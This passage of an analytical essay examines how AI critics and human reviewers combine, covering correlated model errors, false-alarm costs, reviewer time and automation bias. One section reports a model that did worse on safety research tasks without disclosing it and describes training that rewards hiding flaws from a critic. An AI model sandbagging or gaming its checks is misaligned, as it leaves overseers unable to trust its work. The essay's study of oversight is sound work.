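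effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Items that were hard for every judge explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have had. On the same measure, human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset.

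Models' forecasting errors also tend to be more correlated than people's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

Adding more models can help less than their pairwise correlations suggest. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on a set of mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2% of the set, which is more than twice the 2.3% that their pairwise correlations predicted. Because 17 is a small number, the exact ratio is uncertain.

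Agreement among reviewers who share errors is also weaker evidence than it seems. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. In the running example, a second approval from the strong critic raises the share of approved items that are sound from 95.5% to 98.3% if misses are independent, but only to 95.8% if they overlap as much as possible. People may nonetheless trust correlated evidence more. Ben Yaakov and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants were more confident when predicting from two correlated tests, although two uncorrelated tests would have allowed more accurate predictions.

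All of these correlations are between models. The running example depends on the correlation between a model's misses and a person's, which may well be lower. People and models differ to some extent, since only the humans were right on 8.9% of items in the fact-checking study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues.

### A better critic or a different one?

The weak critic catches 45% of flaws. If its misses are independent of the human's, it catches 18 of the 40 flaws the human misses. The strong critic catches 70% of flaws, but if its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the human's, it catches only 17 of those 40. Both critics raise the same number of false alarms, so the weak critic helps slightly more. The two help equally when the strong critic's correlation with the human is about 0.45. A team that chooses a critic by how well it scores alone could therefore choose the less helpful one.

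Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether reviews by two different models find more errors than two reviews by the same model. The test used 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. One fresh review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 found 64 (42.7%).

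GPT-5.4 still missed many of the same errors as the original model. The two reviews found 56 and 64 errors. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54 of the same errors, but they both missed 65, a correlation of about 0.31. It is unclear how much of the gain came from using a different model and how much from GPT-5.4 being a good reviewer, because two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair. The comparison used the original model's best run of three, and an automatic matcher that nobody checked by hand decided which errors counted as found.

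Gorbett and colleagues are more sceptical about choosing a model just because it comes from another family. They tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, using a simple classifier called a probe to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and with another type of probe it was slightly higher. In the running example, lowering the correlation by 0.1 catches only about two more flaws in 100. A large difference in blind spots can outweigh a large difference in accuracy, but choosing a model from a different company may not provide that difference in blind spots.

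Using a different model as the critic can make the work worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), having Claude Opus 4.7 review GPT-5.5's programs fixed 26 failing programs and broke 5 working ones. With the roles reversed, review fixed 3 and broke 13. When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own programs, it fixed 21 and broke 6, so most of the benefit in the first case was available without a second model.

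### When nothing in the code looks wrong

Some flaws are invisible to anyone who doesn't know a particular rule. Zietsman (2026) tested AI reviewers on such flaws in three small experiments, each using five Python functions with one planted bug apiece. Every reviewer examined every function five times without a specification of what the code should do.

The first experiment used textbook bugs, such as a leap-year error, and Claude found all five in every run. In the second, the code broke conventions from fields like insurance and finance. Claude found three of those bugs in all five runs and a fourth in four of the five. It never found the fifth, in which a function interpolated interest rates linearly when the market convention is logarithmic. In an earlier attempt, the functions' descriptions had stated the conventions, so the reviewer could check the code against them. Zietsman replaced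 those descriptions with neutral ones.

The third experiment used five new bugs and four reviewers from three model families, for 100 reviews in total.

| Bug | Claude | Codex (OpenAI) | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserves | 0/5 | 0/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Start of the trading day for gas | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 2/5 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
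| Ship identification number | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Electricity bill | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |

Claude and Codex come from different companies but found the same three bugs, so using both would have caught no more than using one. Adding Gemini would have caught one more. The fuel bug swapped the reserve times for jet and piston aircraft, and in all five runs Claude gave the swapped values as the official rule. A reviewer who didn't know the rule might have become more confident in the faulty code.

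Executable specifications, which are requirements written as runnable tests, caught every bug in all three experiments. They add information that the code doesn't contain. The comparison is unfair, though, because whoever wrote the tests already knew where the bugs were.

Five functions can show that a shared blind spot exists, but not how common such blind spots are. Zietsman designed the functions to test the idea, so they weren't a random sample. Even if they had been, finding five bugs out of five would be compatible with a true hit rate as low as about 48%. Running each review five times doesn't provide 25 independent results, because repeated reviews of the same bug tend to give the same answer. *We Fixed the Scorer First* retracted its planted-defect result because it didn't hold up after a correction for this kind of clustering. Two of the four reviewers in Zietsman's last experiment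 also share an Anthropic base model, and no people took part.

### What is left after training against a critic

So far, the critic hasn't affected which flaws the work contains. It does if a model revises its work, or trains, until the critic stops objecting. Suppose the model repairs all 70 flaws that the strong critic catches. The work is much better, with 30 flaws left instead of 100, but the critic misses all 30. The human may also catch a smaller share of them. If the human's misses are independent of the critic's, the human still catches 60% of the remaining flaws. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, an equally careful human catches only about 7 of the 30, or 23%.

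Training can have a worse effect, because it rewards any work that passes the critic, sound or not. A model that can't repair a flaw can earn the same reward by replacing it with one the critic misses. Suppose it repairs 35 of the 70 flaws and replaces the other 35 this way. There are now 65 flaws, none of which the critic catches. If the human catches 23% of them, about 50 escape, more than the 40 that escaped before there was a critic. If the human catches 60%, only 26 escape. Whether this training helps therefore depends on how much the human's blind spots overlap with the critic's.

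Gorbett and colleagues saw a mild version of this with a much simpler check. They tested probes on a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A probe that accepts both must be wrong about one. When they trained probes on single claims, this check exposed between 20% and 98% of the errors that two probes shared, depending on the data and the type of probe. When they trained on both claims of each pair, which encourages consistent answers, the range fell to between 5% and 77%, because more of the remaining errors were consistent and the check couldn't detect them.

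Selection can have a similar effect without any training. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined code changes that AI agents had written for a standard benchmark. Of 14,446 changes that passed the benchmark's tests, 18.6% failed a stricter set. Three Claude 5.5 models then reviewed 90 changes that had passed the original tests, 55 of which Shen and colleagues classed as wrong. The models accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong changes, depending on the model and how much effort it used. Because these flaws had already passed one check, the share of ordinary bugs a reviewer catches would be a poor guide to the share of these it would catch. However, some of the acceptances may have been reasonable, because for 32 of the 55 the original request may not have required what the stricter tests checked.

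A critic's misses may also be systematic or deliberate. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research tasks without disclosing it. A critic that didn't report particular kinds of flaws could still have a good average hit rate. If the strong critic flagged every flaw except 30 of the 40 that the human misses, it would still catch 70% of flaws but add only 10 to the human's 60.

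## What do false critiques cost the reviewer?

In the running example, only 70 of the strong critic's 250 critiques are correct, a precision of 28%. If only 1% of the items were flawed, precision would fall to about 3%. The reviewer has to check every critique to find the correct ones. At five minutes a check, finding each correct critique takes an average of about 18 minutes in the running example, and nearly two and a half hours if 1% of the items are flawed.

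Even that understates the time spent per extra flaw found, because the reviewer would have found many of those flaws anyway. If the reviewer and the critic miss flaws independently, only 28 of the 70 correct critiques concern flaws the reviewer would miss, so each extra flaw takes about 45 minutes of checking. When 1% of items are flawed, it takes about six hours. That is well worth spending to find a serious security hole, but far too long for a misspelt comment.

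### When is a critique worth showing?

OpenAI's code reviewer uses a test that weighs these costs. Trębacz and colleagues want it to show the findings that maximise:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

The last term covers damage beyond the time spent checking, for example when an author rewrites code that was fine. The result is positive, and the critique worth showing, if:

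P(correct) > (checking cost + false alarm cost) / (cost saved + false alarm cost)

Suppose that catching a flaw saves 60 minutes of later work, checking a critique takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm does further harm equal to 10 lost minutes. A critique then needs at least a 21% chance of being correct to be worth showing. The strong critic's average critique has a 28% chance, so showing it saves about 5 minutes on average. But if the reviewer would have caught 60% of those flaws alone, a correct critique saves only 24 minutes on average, and showing the critique loses about 5 minutes instead.

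The threshold is much lower for flaws that would cause a lot of work. If a flaw would cause 40 hours of work, a critique needs less than a 1% chance of being correct to be worth reading, or about 1.5% after allowing for what the reviewer would find alone, so even a critic with 3% precision would be worth reading. Facebook made a similar judgement about its static analysis tools, which look for bugs in code without running it. According to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, the company tolerates more false alarms from checks for security and privacy problems than from checks for style.

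Even a correct critique may not be worth anyone's attention. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook.

Users can write guidelines that tell OpenAI's reviewer to report anything from only the most critical and certain problems to as many findings as possible. CriticGPT involved a similar trade-off, in which catching more real bugs meant also reporting more invented ones.

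The time it takes to check each flag helps explain why OpenAI puts precision first for human readers but not for training checks. In training, no engineer spends five minutes on each flag, so false alarms waste almost no human time, while a missed error may be rewarded. A training check can also have extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer has to guess what the developer intended. False alarms still do some harm in training. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model over-optimised to pass the check may learn to write overly cautious or stylised code.

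### What does it mean when people act on a comment?

OpenAI reports that authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The figure is 46% for comments on changes written entirely by Codex and 53% for comments on changes written by people. The lower figure for Codex's code could mean that the reviewer is wrong about it more often, or that people put less effort into fixing code they didn't write.

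These are the developer's own figures, but an outside study found a similar rate. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined AI review comments in 341 open-source Python projects. Project members had marked 54.8% of Codex's 2,267 comments as resolved, compared with 67.2% for Cursor and 72.9% for GitHub's Copilot. About 89% of Codex's resolved comments concerned functional defects, while Copilot's were spread across documentation, design and other matters. Documentation fixes may be easier to accept, so Copilot's higher rate doesn't show that it is the most precise.

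Whether an author acts on a comment or leaves it unresolved doesn't prove whether the comment was right. An author may believe a false critique, or make a harmless change to get rid of it. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments and classed 67 comments as incorrect. In 112 cases the developers said the code was deliberately written that way, and in 114 they had accepted the comment without marking it resolved. But fewer than 7% of unresolved comments had received any reply, and those without one may have been worse.

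Whether developers act on warnings also depends heavily on when they see them. Facebook first ran Infer, one of its static analysis tools, overnight and assigned the resulting bugs to developers, who fixed almost none of them. When the company moved the same warnings into code review, developers fixed over 70%, although the share of false warnings hadn't changed. Developers told the Infer team that the overnight reports had forced them to drop their current work and think about an unrelated problem.

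In 2009, hundreds of Google engineers spent a week on warnings from a tool called FindBugs. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* reports that they reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports for 44%, but fixed only 16%. Many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix, so the share of comments that people act on is better for spotting a bad check than for estimating precision. Amazon's *Long term static analysis rule quality monitoring using true negatives* similarly treats frequently ignored recommendations as a sign that a rule is often wrong or hard to act on.

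### How should a reviewer spend an hour?

Time spent on critiques is time not spent searching. To see how much this matters, suppose a reviewer has 60 minutes for one piece of work. Working alone for t minutes, they catch a share of its flaws equal to:

1 − exp(−t/65)

This gives 60% after an hour, as in the running example, and 37% after half an hour. The early minutes are the most productive because the reviewer finds the easier flaws first.

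Now a critic makes n critiques of this piece of work, each of which takes five minutes to check. The reviewer adopts 90% of the correct ones, as before, and searches in the time that remains. If misses are independent:

hit rate = 1 − exp(−(60 − 5n)/65) × (1 − 0.90c)

| Critiques to check | Minutes left to search | Flaws caught with weak critic | Flaws caught with strong critic |
|---|---|---|---|
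| 3 | 45 | 70% | 81% |
| 6 | 30 | 62% | 77% |
| 9 | 15 | 53% | 71% |
| 12 | 0 | 41% | 63% |

The critic's hit rate is the same in every row, so the extra critiques are all false alarms. With the weak critic, six critiques leave the reviewer barely better off than working alone, and nine leave them clearly worse off. The reviewer breaks even at about 34 minutes of checking. The strong critic is still slightly better than no critic when the reviewer does no searching.

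A critic that finds fewer flaws can therefore help the reviewer catch more. Suppose the weak critic's developers cut its critiques from nine to three, which lowers its hit rate from 45% to 35%. The reviewer now catches 66% of the flaws instead of 53%, because they have half an hour more to search. OpenAI's decision to put precision first can thus help a reviewer with limited time catch more flaws, even though it may seem to sacrifice safety for convenience.

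Five minutes is also an average, and some critiques take far longer. In a talk about OpenAI's reviewer, Trębacz described dismissing a comment as wrong, then discovering after an hour of investigating that it was right. One such critique would use up the whole budget. OpenAI also hired very experienced engineers to evaluate the reviewer's comments, and they found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain.

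### Does review take longer in practice?

One company's records suggest that it can. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) studied Beko, a home-appliance maker whose software teams had adopted a reviewer based on GPT-4. The study covered 4,335 pull requests, or proposed code changes, from three projects, and the 1,568 most recent came after the tool was introduced.

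Developers had to label what they did with each comment. Of 1,408 labelled comments, they marked 73.8% as resolved and 21.3% as "won't fix", the label for comments that were faulty or impossible to implement. The average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. The tool left an average of 3.65 comments per pull request, while human reviewers left about 0.3. If each of the tool's comments took five minutes to check, that would be about 18 minutes per pull request. Some developers complained that each fix triggered a new review, often with redundant comments.

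Closing time includes waiting and fixing real bugs, so the extra two and a half hours don't measure the time lost to false critiques. The before-and-after comparison had no control group, so other changes at the company could also have contributed. Cihan and colleagues mention that much of their data came from the summer, when many developers were on holiday. The 73.8% is also uncertain, because some developers may have chosen "resolved" just to clear a comment.

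Closing times also differed across the three projects. They rose by about half or more in two but fell by half in the third, from 6 hours 6 minutes to 3 hours 7 minutes. In that third project, human reviewers' comments fell from 0.37 to 0.08 per pull request. The tool may have dealt with problems before the human reviewers arrived, or the reviewers may have looked less carefully, in which case the time was saved by weakening human review. Closing times don't show which happened.

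### How many false alarms will people tolerate?

So far the reviewer has checked every critique with the same care, but people who see many false alarms may stop doing so. Makers of static analysis tools have dealt with this problem for decades, and several have set limits on false alarms. In their field, the "false positive rate" usually means the share of warnings that are false. By that measure, the strong critic's rate is 72%, even though it wrongly flags only 20% of sound items.

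Google counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no positive action, even if the warning was correct. It allows a rate of up to 10% for warnings shown during code review and zero for checks that stop a program from compiling. Reviewers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on each warning, and if the ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks exceeds 10%, Google disables the check until its authors improve it. A later book chapter by Google reports an overall effective false positive rate of just below 5%.

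Other limits are somewhat looser. Christakis and Bird (2016), in *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, report that the makers of Coverity, a commercial tool, aim for a false-warning rate below 20%. Christakis and Bird also asked Microsoft developers what rate they would accept. Ninety per cent would accept a rate of 5%, but only 47% would accept 15% and 24% would accept 20%.

The strong critic could not meet these limits just by being stricter. On the bell-curve model used earlier, with d′ unchanged, raising its precision to 50% would cut its hit rate from 70% to about 34%. At 80% precision, Coverity's limit, it would catch 5 or 6 flaws in 100, and at 90% it would catch about one. The exact figures depend on the far tails of the curves, where the model is least reliable, but the hit rate would clearly fall steeply. Static analysis tools avoid this drop mostly by looking for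 narrow patterns that are nearly always mistakes. Google describes most of its checks as relatively simple.

Google's 10% limit depends on clicks, and many ignored warnings may get no click at all. Comparing it with the share of OpenAI's comments that lead to no change, which is almost half, may therefore make OpenAI's reviewer look noisier than it is. The reactions to OpenAI's comments might be a fairer comparison, and over 80% of those are positive. A reviewer that finds deeper bugs can also justify more false alarms, because each correct comment is more valuable.

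### What happens when trust is lost?

Google once posted FindBugs warnings automatically in code review, but stopped in 2011, partly because false positives had made developers lose confidence in the tool. Google also found repeatedly that developers ignored compiler warnings, so instead of showing them, it now either blocks the code or raises the problem during code review.

The survey evidence is weaker. Christakis and Bird conclude that high false positive rates lead to disuse, and developers did rank false positives among their main complaints. One wrote that many people ignored their team's tool for that reason. But only 9% of respondents had stopped using such tools, and their main reasons were a change of team policy, a move to another team or company, and not finding a suitable tool. Developers were also almost evenly split on whether they would rather have fewer false positives or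 fewer missed bugs.

People who keep using a noisy tool may still become worse at judging its warnings. *Two models of developer response to false positive warnings* (2010) quotes the concern that someone who has seen many false positives is more likely to mistake a real problem for a false positive. In the running example, this would lower a, the acceptance rate for correct critiques. Suppose the weak critic makes six critiques in the hour, and a falls from 0.90 to 0.50. If the reviewer still spends five minutes on each, they catch 51% of flaws, fewer than if they ignored the critic.

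But a sceptical reviewer will probably spend less time on each critique, which can be an advantage. If they spend one minute on each and still recognise half of the correct ones, they catch 66% of flaws, compared with 62% if they check each one carefully. Quick dismissal does more harm when the critic is good, particularly if its most valuable critiques are the hardest to confirm. Trębacz would have missed a real problem by giving up after the first minute.

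Trust can also grow. Google first showed only high-confidence warnings, and later offered optional checks to individual projects. Users worried that one check, which suggested ways to make Java code more readable, would be too noisy, but they eventually asked for more of its results. It may therefore be better to introduce a critic with a few reliable critiques and add more later.

Recent evidence suggests that most developers haven't given up on AI reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company. Of those asked how they responded to AI comments on code they reviewed, 89% said they had checked whether comments were valid, and only 4% mostly ignored them. Respondents also reported problems that occurred at least half the time: 35% found AI comments inaccurate, 39% found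 them too numerous, and 28% found them difficult or slow to verify. One interviewee said that people would ignore early versions of a review bot because they were "super noisy".

### Do critics relieve overloaded reviewers?

The same survey found that AI-written code has made reviewing harder to keep up with. Among respondents who had worked as developers before AI-assisted coding, 56% said keeping up had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. Respondents who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who didn't, probably because heavy workloads lead people to try it. Even so, 78% of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviewing and 68% said it had made them faster, though the survey didn't measure quality or speed directly.

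Other evidence points to a growing load on reviewers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, which found the fall in review comments on open-source AI projects, also found that the median increase in code submitted by regular contributors was 183% between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) studied 978 posts by developers, and a dominant theme was that code is much easier to generate than to review. Some teams had responded by refusing to review changes of more than 500 lines.

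The evidence is less clear on whether people are reviewing less as a result. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined accepted AI-written pull requests. The share that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written ones. But in 40% of AI-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the AI to write it. The study found that AI-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less if not.

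The attention budget may explain why overloaded reviewers turn to imperfect critics. With an hour for review, three critiques from the weak critic raise the share of flaws caught from 60% to 70%. With half an hour, they raise it from 37% to 53%, a larger gain, because the reviewer has had less time to find flaws alone. But if a manager halves the review time because the weak critic is available, the share caught falls from 60% to 53%. With the strong critic it would rise to 71%, so the shorter review would be an improvement, provided that the critic and the human don't miss too many of the same flaws.

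## Why do people follow wrong critiques, or stop looking where the critic is silent?

So far, we have assumed that a reviewer with a critic has less time to search but searches just as carefully, and can tell correct critiques from false ones fairly well. People often fail to do either. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) define automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it, and warn that this bias can erode people's ability to control AI systems.

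Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person acts on wrong advice, such as a false critique. In an error of omission, they miss a problem because the automation didn't flag it. Omissions often come from complacency, in which the person pays less attention because the automation seems to be catching the problems. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found that complacency sets in when several tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

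### What happens if the reviewer stops searching

A reviewer who also searches for flaws can catch ones the critic misses. If they stop searching, the arrangement becomes the filter chain described earlier, although nobody decided to change it. The reviewer then catches a flaw only if the critic raises it and they accept the critique.

Most reviewers will probably slacken rather than stop. Let h* be the share of flaws they still find for themselves when they have a critic. The share caught is then:

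1 − (1 − h*)(1 − ca)

Setting this equal to h, the hit rate without a critic, gives the break-even point:

h* = 1 − (1 − h) / (1 − ca)

For the weak critic this is 1 − 0.40/0.595, or about 0.33. If the reviewer's own hit rate falls from 60% to below 33%, they catch fewer flaws with the critic than they would alone. For the strong critic the formula gives a negative number, so complacency alone can't bring detection below the unaided level. Even a reviewer who never searches catches 63% of flaws by reading the strong critic's critiques.

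| Flaws the reviewer still finds alone, of 100 | Total caught with weak critic | Total caught with strong critic |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 76 | 85 |
| 45 | 67 | 80 |
| 33 | 60 | 75 |
| 15 | 49 | 69 |
| 0 | 41 | 63 |

Checking critiques can use up most of this margin by itself. A reviewer who spends half of a one-hour review on the weak critic's critiques is already down to 37%, so very little complacency would wipe out the benefit.

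The formula assumes that the reviewer still adopts 90% of correct critiques. If the reviewer adopts fewer than 86% and stops searching entirely, detection falls below 60% even with the strong critic. The formula also assumes that the critic and the reviewer miss flaws independently. If the critic found only flaws that the reviewer would have found anyway, any reduction in the reviewer's searching would lower the total.

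False alarms can rise as well. Suppose the reviewer stops searching and adopts half of the strong critic's false critiques instead of 20%. They catch 63 flaws and wrongly block 90 sound items, compared with 60 and 45 when working alone. With the critic, they catch three more flaws but raise 45 more false alarms, so the result is worse unless a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm.

### How much do people slacken?

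Some of the best evidence comes from mammography, where hospitals have long used software that marks suspicious areas for a human reader. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examines what readers do when the software is wrong. Twenty British film readers reviewed 60 cases, half of them with cancer, deliberately chosen to include many cancers that the software had missed. Of the 30 cancers, the software had marked the right place in only 10, only the wrong places in 11, and nothing in 9.

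The readers missed so many cancers that Alberdi and colleagues wondered whether the cases were simply too hard. To check, they had 19 other readers judge the same cases without the software.

| Share of decisions that were correct | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked in the right place | 90% | 81% |
| Cancers marked only in the wrong place | 66% | 53% |
| Cancers with no marks | 46% | 21% |
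| Normal cases with no marks | 88% | 94% |

The cases were hard, but the software seems to have made readers do worse on them. Experienced readers later judged that six of the cancers were probably impossible to see. Excluding those six, readers recalled 54% of the unmarked cancers without the software and 33% with it.

Suppose the weak critic affected the reviewer in the running example to the same degree, but only on items where it raised no critique. To catch 60 flaws overall, the reviewer would need to find about 31% of the flaws in those items, slightly below the earlier 33% because the reviewer still searches the flagged items properly. The reviewer's detection rate on the unflagged items would fall from 60% to 27% if it dropped in the same proportion as from 46% to 21%, or to 37% if it dropped in the same proportion as from 54% to 33%. Both rates are near 31%, so the weak critic would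 be close to useless for catching flaws.

The real effect may be smaller, for several reasons. Alberdi and colleagues couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The readers with software recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers and fewer of the normal cases, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. They had also used the software in an earlier trial, where it missed far fewer cancers, and nobody told them that this set was different. That trial found no significant effect of the software on readers' average performance.

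The readers may have searched just as much. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some noticed an abnormality, saw that the software hadn't marked it, and decided it was harmless. Similarly, an engineer reviewing code might have a doubt about a function and drop it because the critic raised nothing. Telling reviewers to search everything wouldn't prevent that kind of omission.

It can be reasonable to take some reassurance from a critic's silence. The weak critic is silent on 775 items, 55 of them flawed, so an item it passes has a 7% chance of being flawed instead of the usual 10%. The mammography readers also made fewer false recalls when the software marked nothing (6% instead of 12%). But if the reviewer in the running example cut correct and mistaken objections on those 775 items in the same proportions as the mammography readers did, they would lose about 18 correct objections and avoid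 about 18 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a missed flaw is no worse than a false alarm.

### Rare flaws and early stopping

Flaws are usually rare, and people are worse at finding rare things. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which people missed 7% of targets that appeared half the time, but 30% of targets that appeared 1% of the time. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and need more evidence before they report one.

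An aid can add to this problem. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) had 24 people search mammograms for a cancer that appeared in 2% of the images. A red box marked the cancer in 60% of the images that had one, marked the wrong place in 20%, and didn't appear in the other 20%. People missed 5.6% of the cancers when the box was right, 14.8% when it was in the wrong place, and 25.8% when there was no box. In a separate experiment without boxes, people missed 10.2%.

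Averaged over the three kinds of image, people with boxes missed about 11.5% of the cancers, slightly more than people without boxes. Correct boxes helped, but people did so much worse on the other images that the gain was lost. They also spent less time on images that had neither a cancer nor a box, averaging 0.67 seconds, compared with 0.93 seconds in the experiment without boxes. They may have stopped searching early, but they also had far more practice, with 5,000 images instead of 1,000, which could have made them faster.

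In a harder version of the task, however, where people searched for a range of masses rather than a single kind, the aid's silence didn't increase misses. People missed 20.0% of the rare cancers without the aid and 16.3% when they had it but no box appeared. But the false alarm rate rose from 13% without the aid to 32% on unmarked images and 47% on wrongly marked ones. People who had the aid seem to have become more willing to report a cancer on any image, which would keep any loss of care from showing up in the miss rate.

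The participants were not trained radiologists, and they decided in a second or two. The results show how an aid can change both the search and the criterion, but they are a poor basis for estimating how large the change would be for an engineer who reads code for an hour.

### Is there a level of reliability below which an aid does harm?

Designers of alarms and decision aids often cite 70% as the reliability, or share of correct judgments, above which an aid helps rather than harms performance. The figure comes from a 2007 synthesis by Wickens and Dixon, which drew 35 comparisons from 20 studies of people doing a task with and without an imperfect aid. They scored each comparison by whether the aid made performance significantly better or worse, then fitted a line relating the scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed from harm to benefit at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95% confidence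 interval of 0.63 to 0.77.

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft was good enough to show to more controllers. They counted 16 studies in the original synthesis, dropped seven, mostly for lack of a usable comparison with unaided performance, and added three. They used the size of each effect instead of scoring results by statistical significance. The crossover was 0.65, but the confidence interval ran from 0.39 to 0.72, so the result only weakly supports the original estimate.

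The crossover also could not have been estimated without two of the twelve studies, the only ones to find that aids made average performance worse in any comparison. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in the results, and neither the aid's hit rate nor its precision had a statistically significant relationship with how much it helped.

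Aids with similar reliability had very different effects. In a visual search task, an aid that was right 67% of the time improved performance by about three standard deviations. In drone-operation simulations, aids that were right 64% of the time worsened performance by 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations. *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation* also found a benefit below the supposed threshold. Its least reliable alarm was right 68.75% of the time and mostly erred by missing problems, but people monitored a system better with it than without it. However, they had to work harder and did relatively worse at a second task.

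One of the aids that Rein and colleagues included resembled the strong critic in the running example. It flagged 75% of targets and 25% of non-targets, and only 23% of its flags were correct. Students who used it in a visual search task still did between one and two standard deviations better than students without it. An aid with low precision isn't necessarily harmful, at least when people can check a flag at a glance. This may not hold for critiques that take five minutes to check.

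Reliability in this sense is accuracy, so it has the same problem with rare flaws. When 10% of items are flawed, the weak critic is right on 76.5% of them and passes the 70% test, but only 20% of its critiques are correct. When half are flawed, it is right on 62.5% and fails, even though 69% of its critiques are correct.

Rein and colleagues faced the same difficulty with the aircraft tool. The tool beat the threshold if they credited it for every pair of aircraft it correctly left unflagged, and fell short if they gave it no credit for those pairs. They concluded that controllers would have to help decide which pairs were close enough to count.

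The reviewer's unaided skill matters as well. Someone who catches 80% of flaws unaided does worse with the weak critic than alone once their own hit rate falls below 66%, and worse with the strong critic once that rate falls below 46%. Complacency can't make someone who catches only 30% unaided do worse with either critic than alone, provided they still accept most correct critiques. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the earlier mammography trial and found a similar pattern. The software helped less skilled readers with easier cancers but hindered the best readers with difficult ones.

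### Why people also ignore good advice

Other experiments have found almost the opposite of automation bias. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, showed people images of blue and orange dots and asked which colour was more common. An aid gave its answer before each image appeared, and people knew it was right 93% of the time. Across three experiments, people were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% with the aid, so they would have done better by copying its answer every time.

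Bartlett and McCarley compared these results with several ways of combining the person's judgment with the aid's. The best possible combination would have given a d′ about 1.0 higher than people reached with the aid. Even the OR rule, applied mechanically, would have given a d′ between 0.4 and 0.5 higher. People did better than they would have by tossing a coin whenever they and the aid disagreed. Neither showing how strong the aid's evidence was on each image nor awarding points for correct answers made a detectable difference.

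*Leaving money on the table* found that the shortfall was largest with the most reliable aid and was also larger when the task was harder, which are the conditions where an aid can help most. The study attributes the shortfall to people failing to depend on the aid more as it got better or as their task got harder, and describes the loss of accuracy as substantial.

People may also decline to look at advice when they have a choice, even if they rely on it when it appears automatically. In one condition of Kunar's 2022 experiment, participants first judged a mammogram without the computer's marks and could then choose to see them. They did so on only 34% of trials, and were not significantly more likely to do so when there was a cancer. When the marks appeared automatically, the same participants missed more cancers if the mark was absent or misplaced than if it was correct.

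### How over-reliance and disuse can both be true

The two findings partly reflect different comparisons. Studies of over-reliance compare people's performance on the items the aid gets wrong with how they would do alone. Studies of disuse compare people's overall performance with the best they could achieve. Someone who follows a 93%-reliable aid on most disagreements, but not all, will sometimes follow it when it is wrong and sometimes overrule it when it is right. The same behavior would therefore count as over-reliance in one kind of study and disuse in the other.

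People also seem to adjust too little to how good an aid is. That would explain why, in the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar reviewed, they gave useless aids too much weight and good ones too little. Wickens and Colcombe describe this pattern in earlier research. When an aid was more reliable than they were, people did better with it than they would have alone, but worse than if they had relied on it completely. When its reliability was below about 75%, they might keep relying on it even when they would have done better to ignore it.

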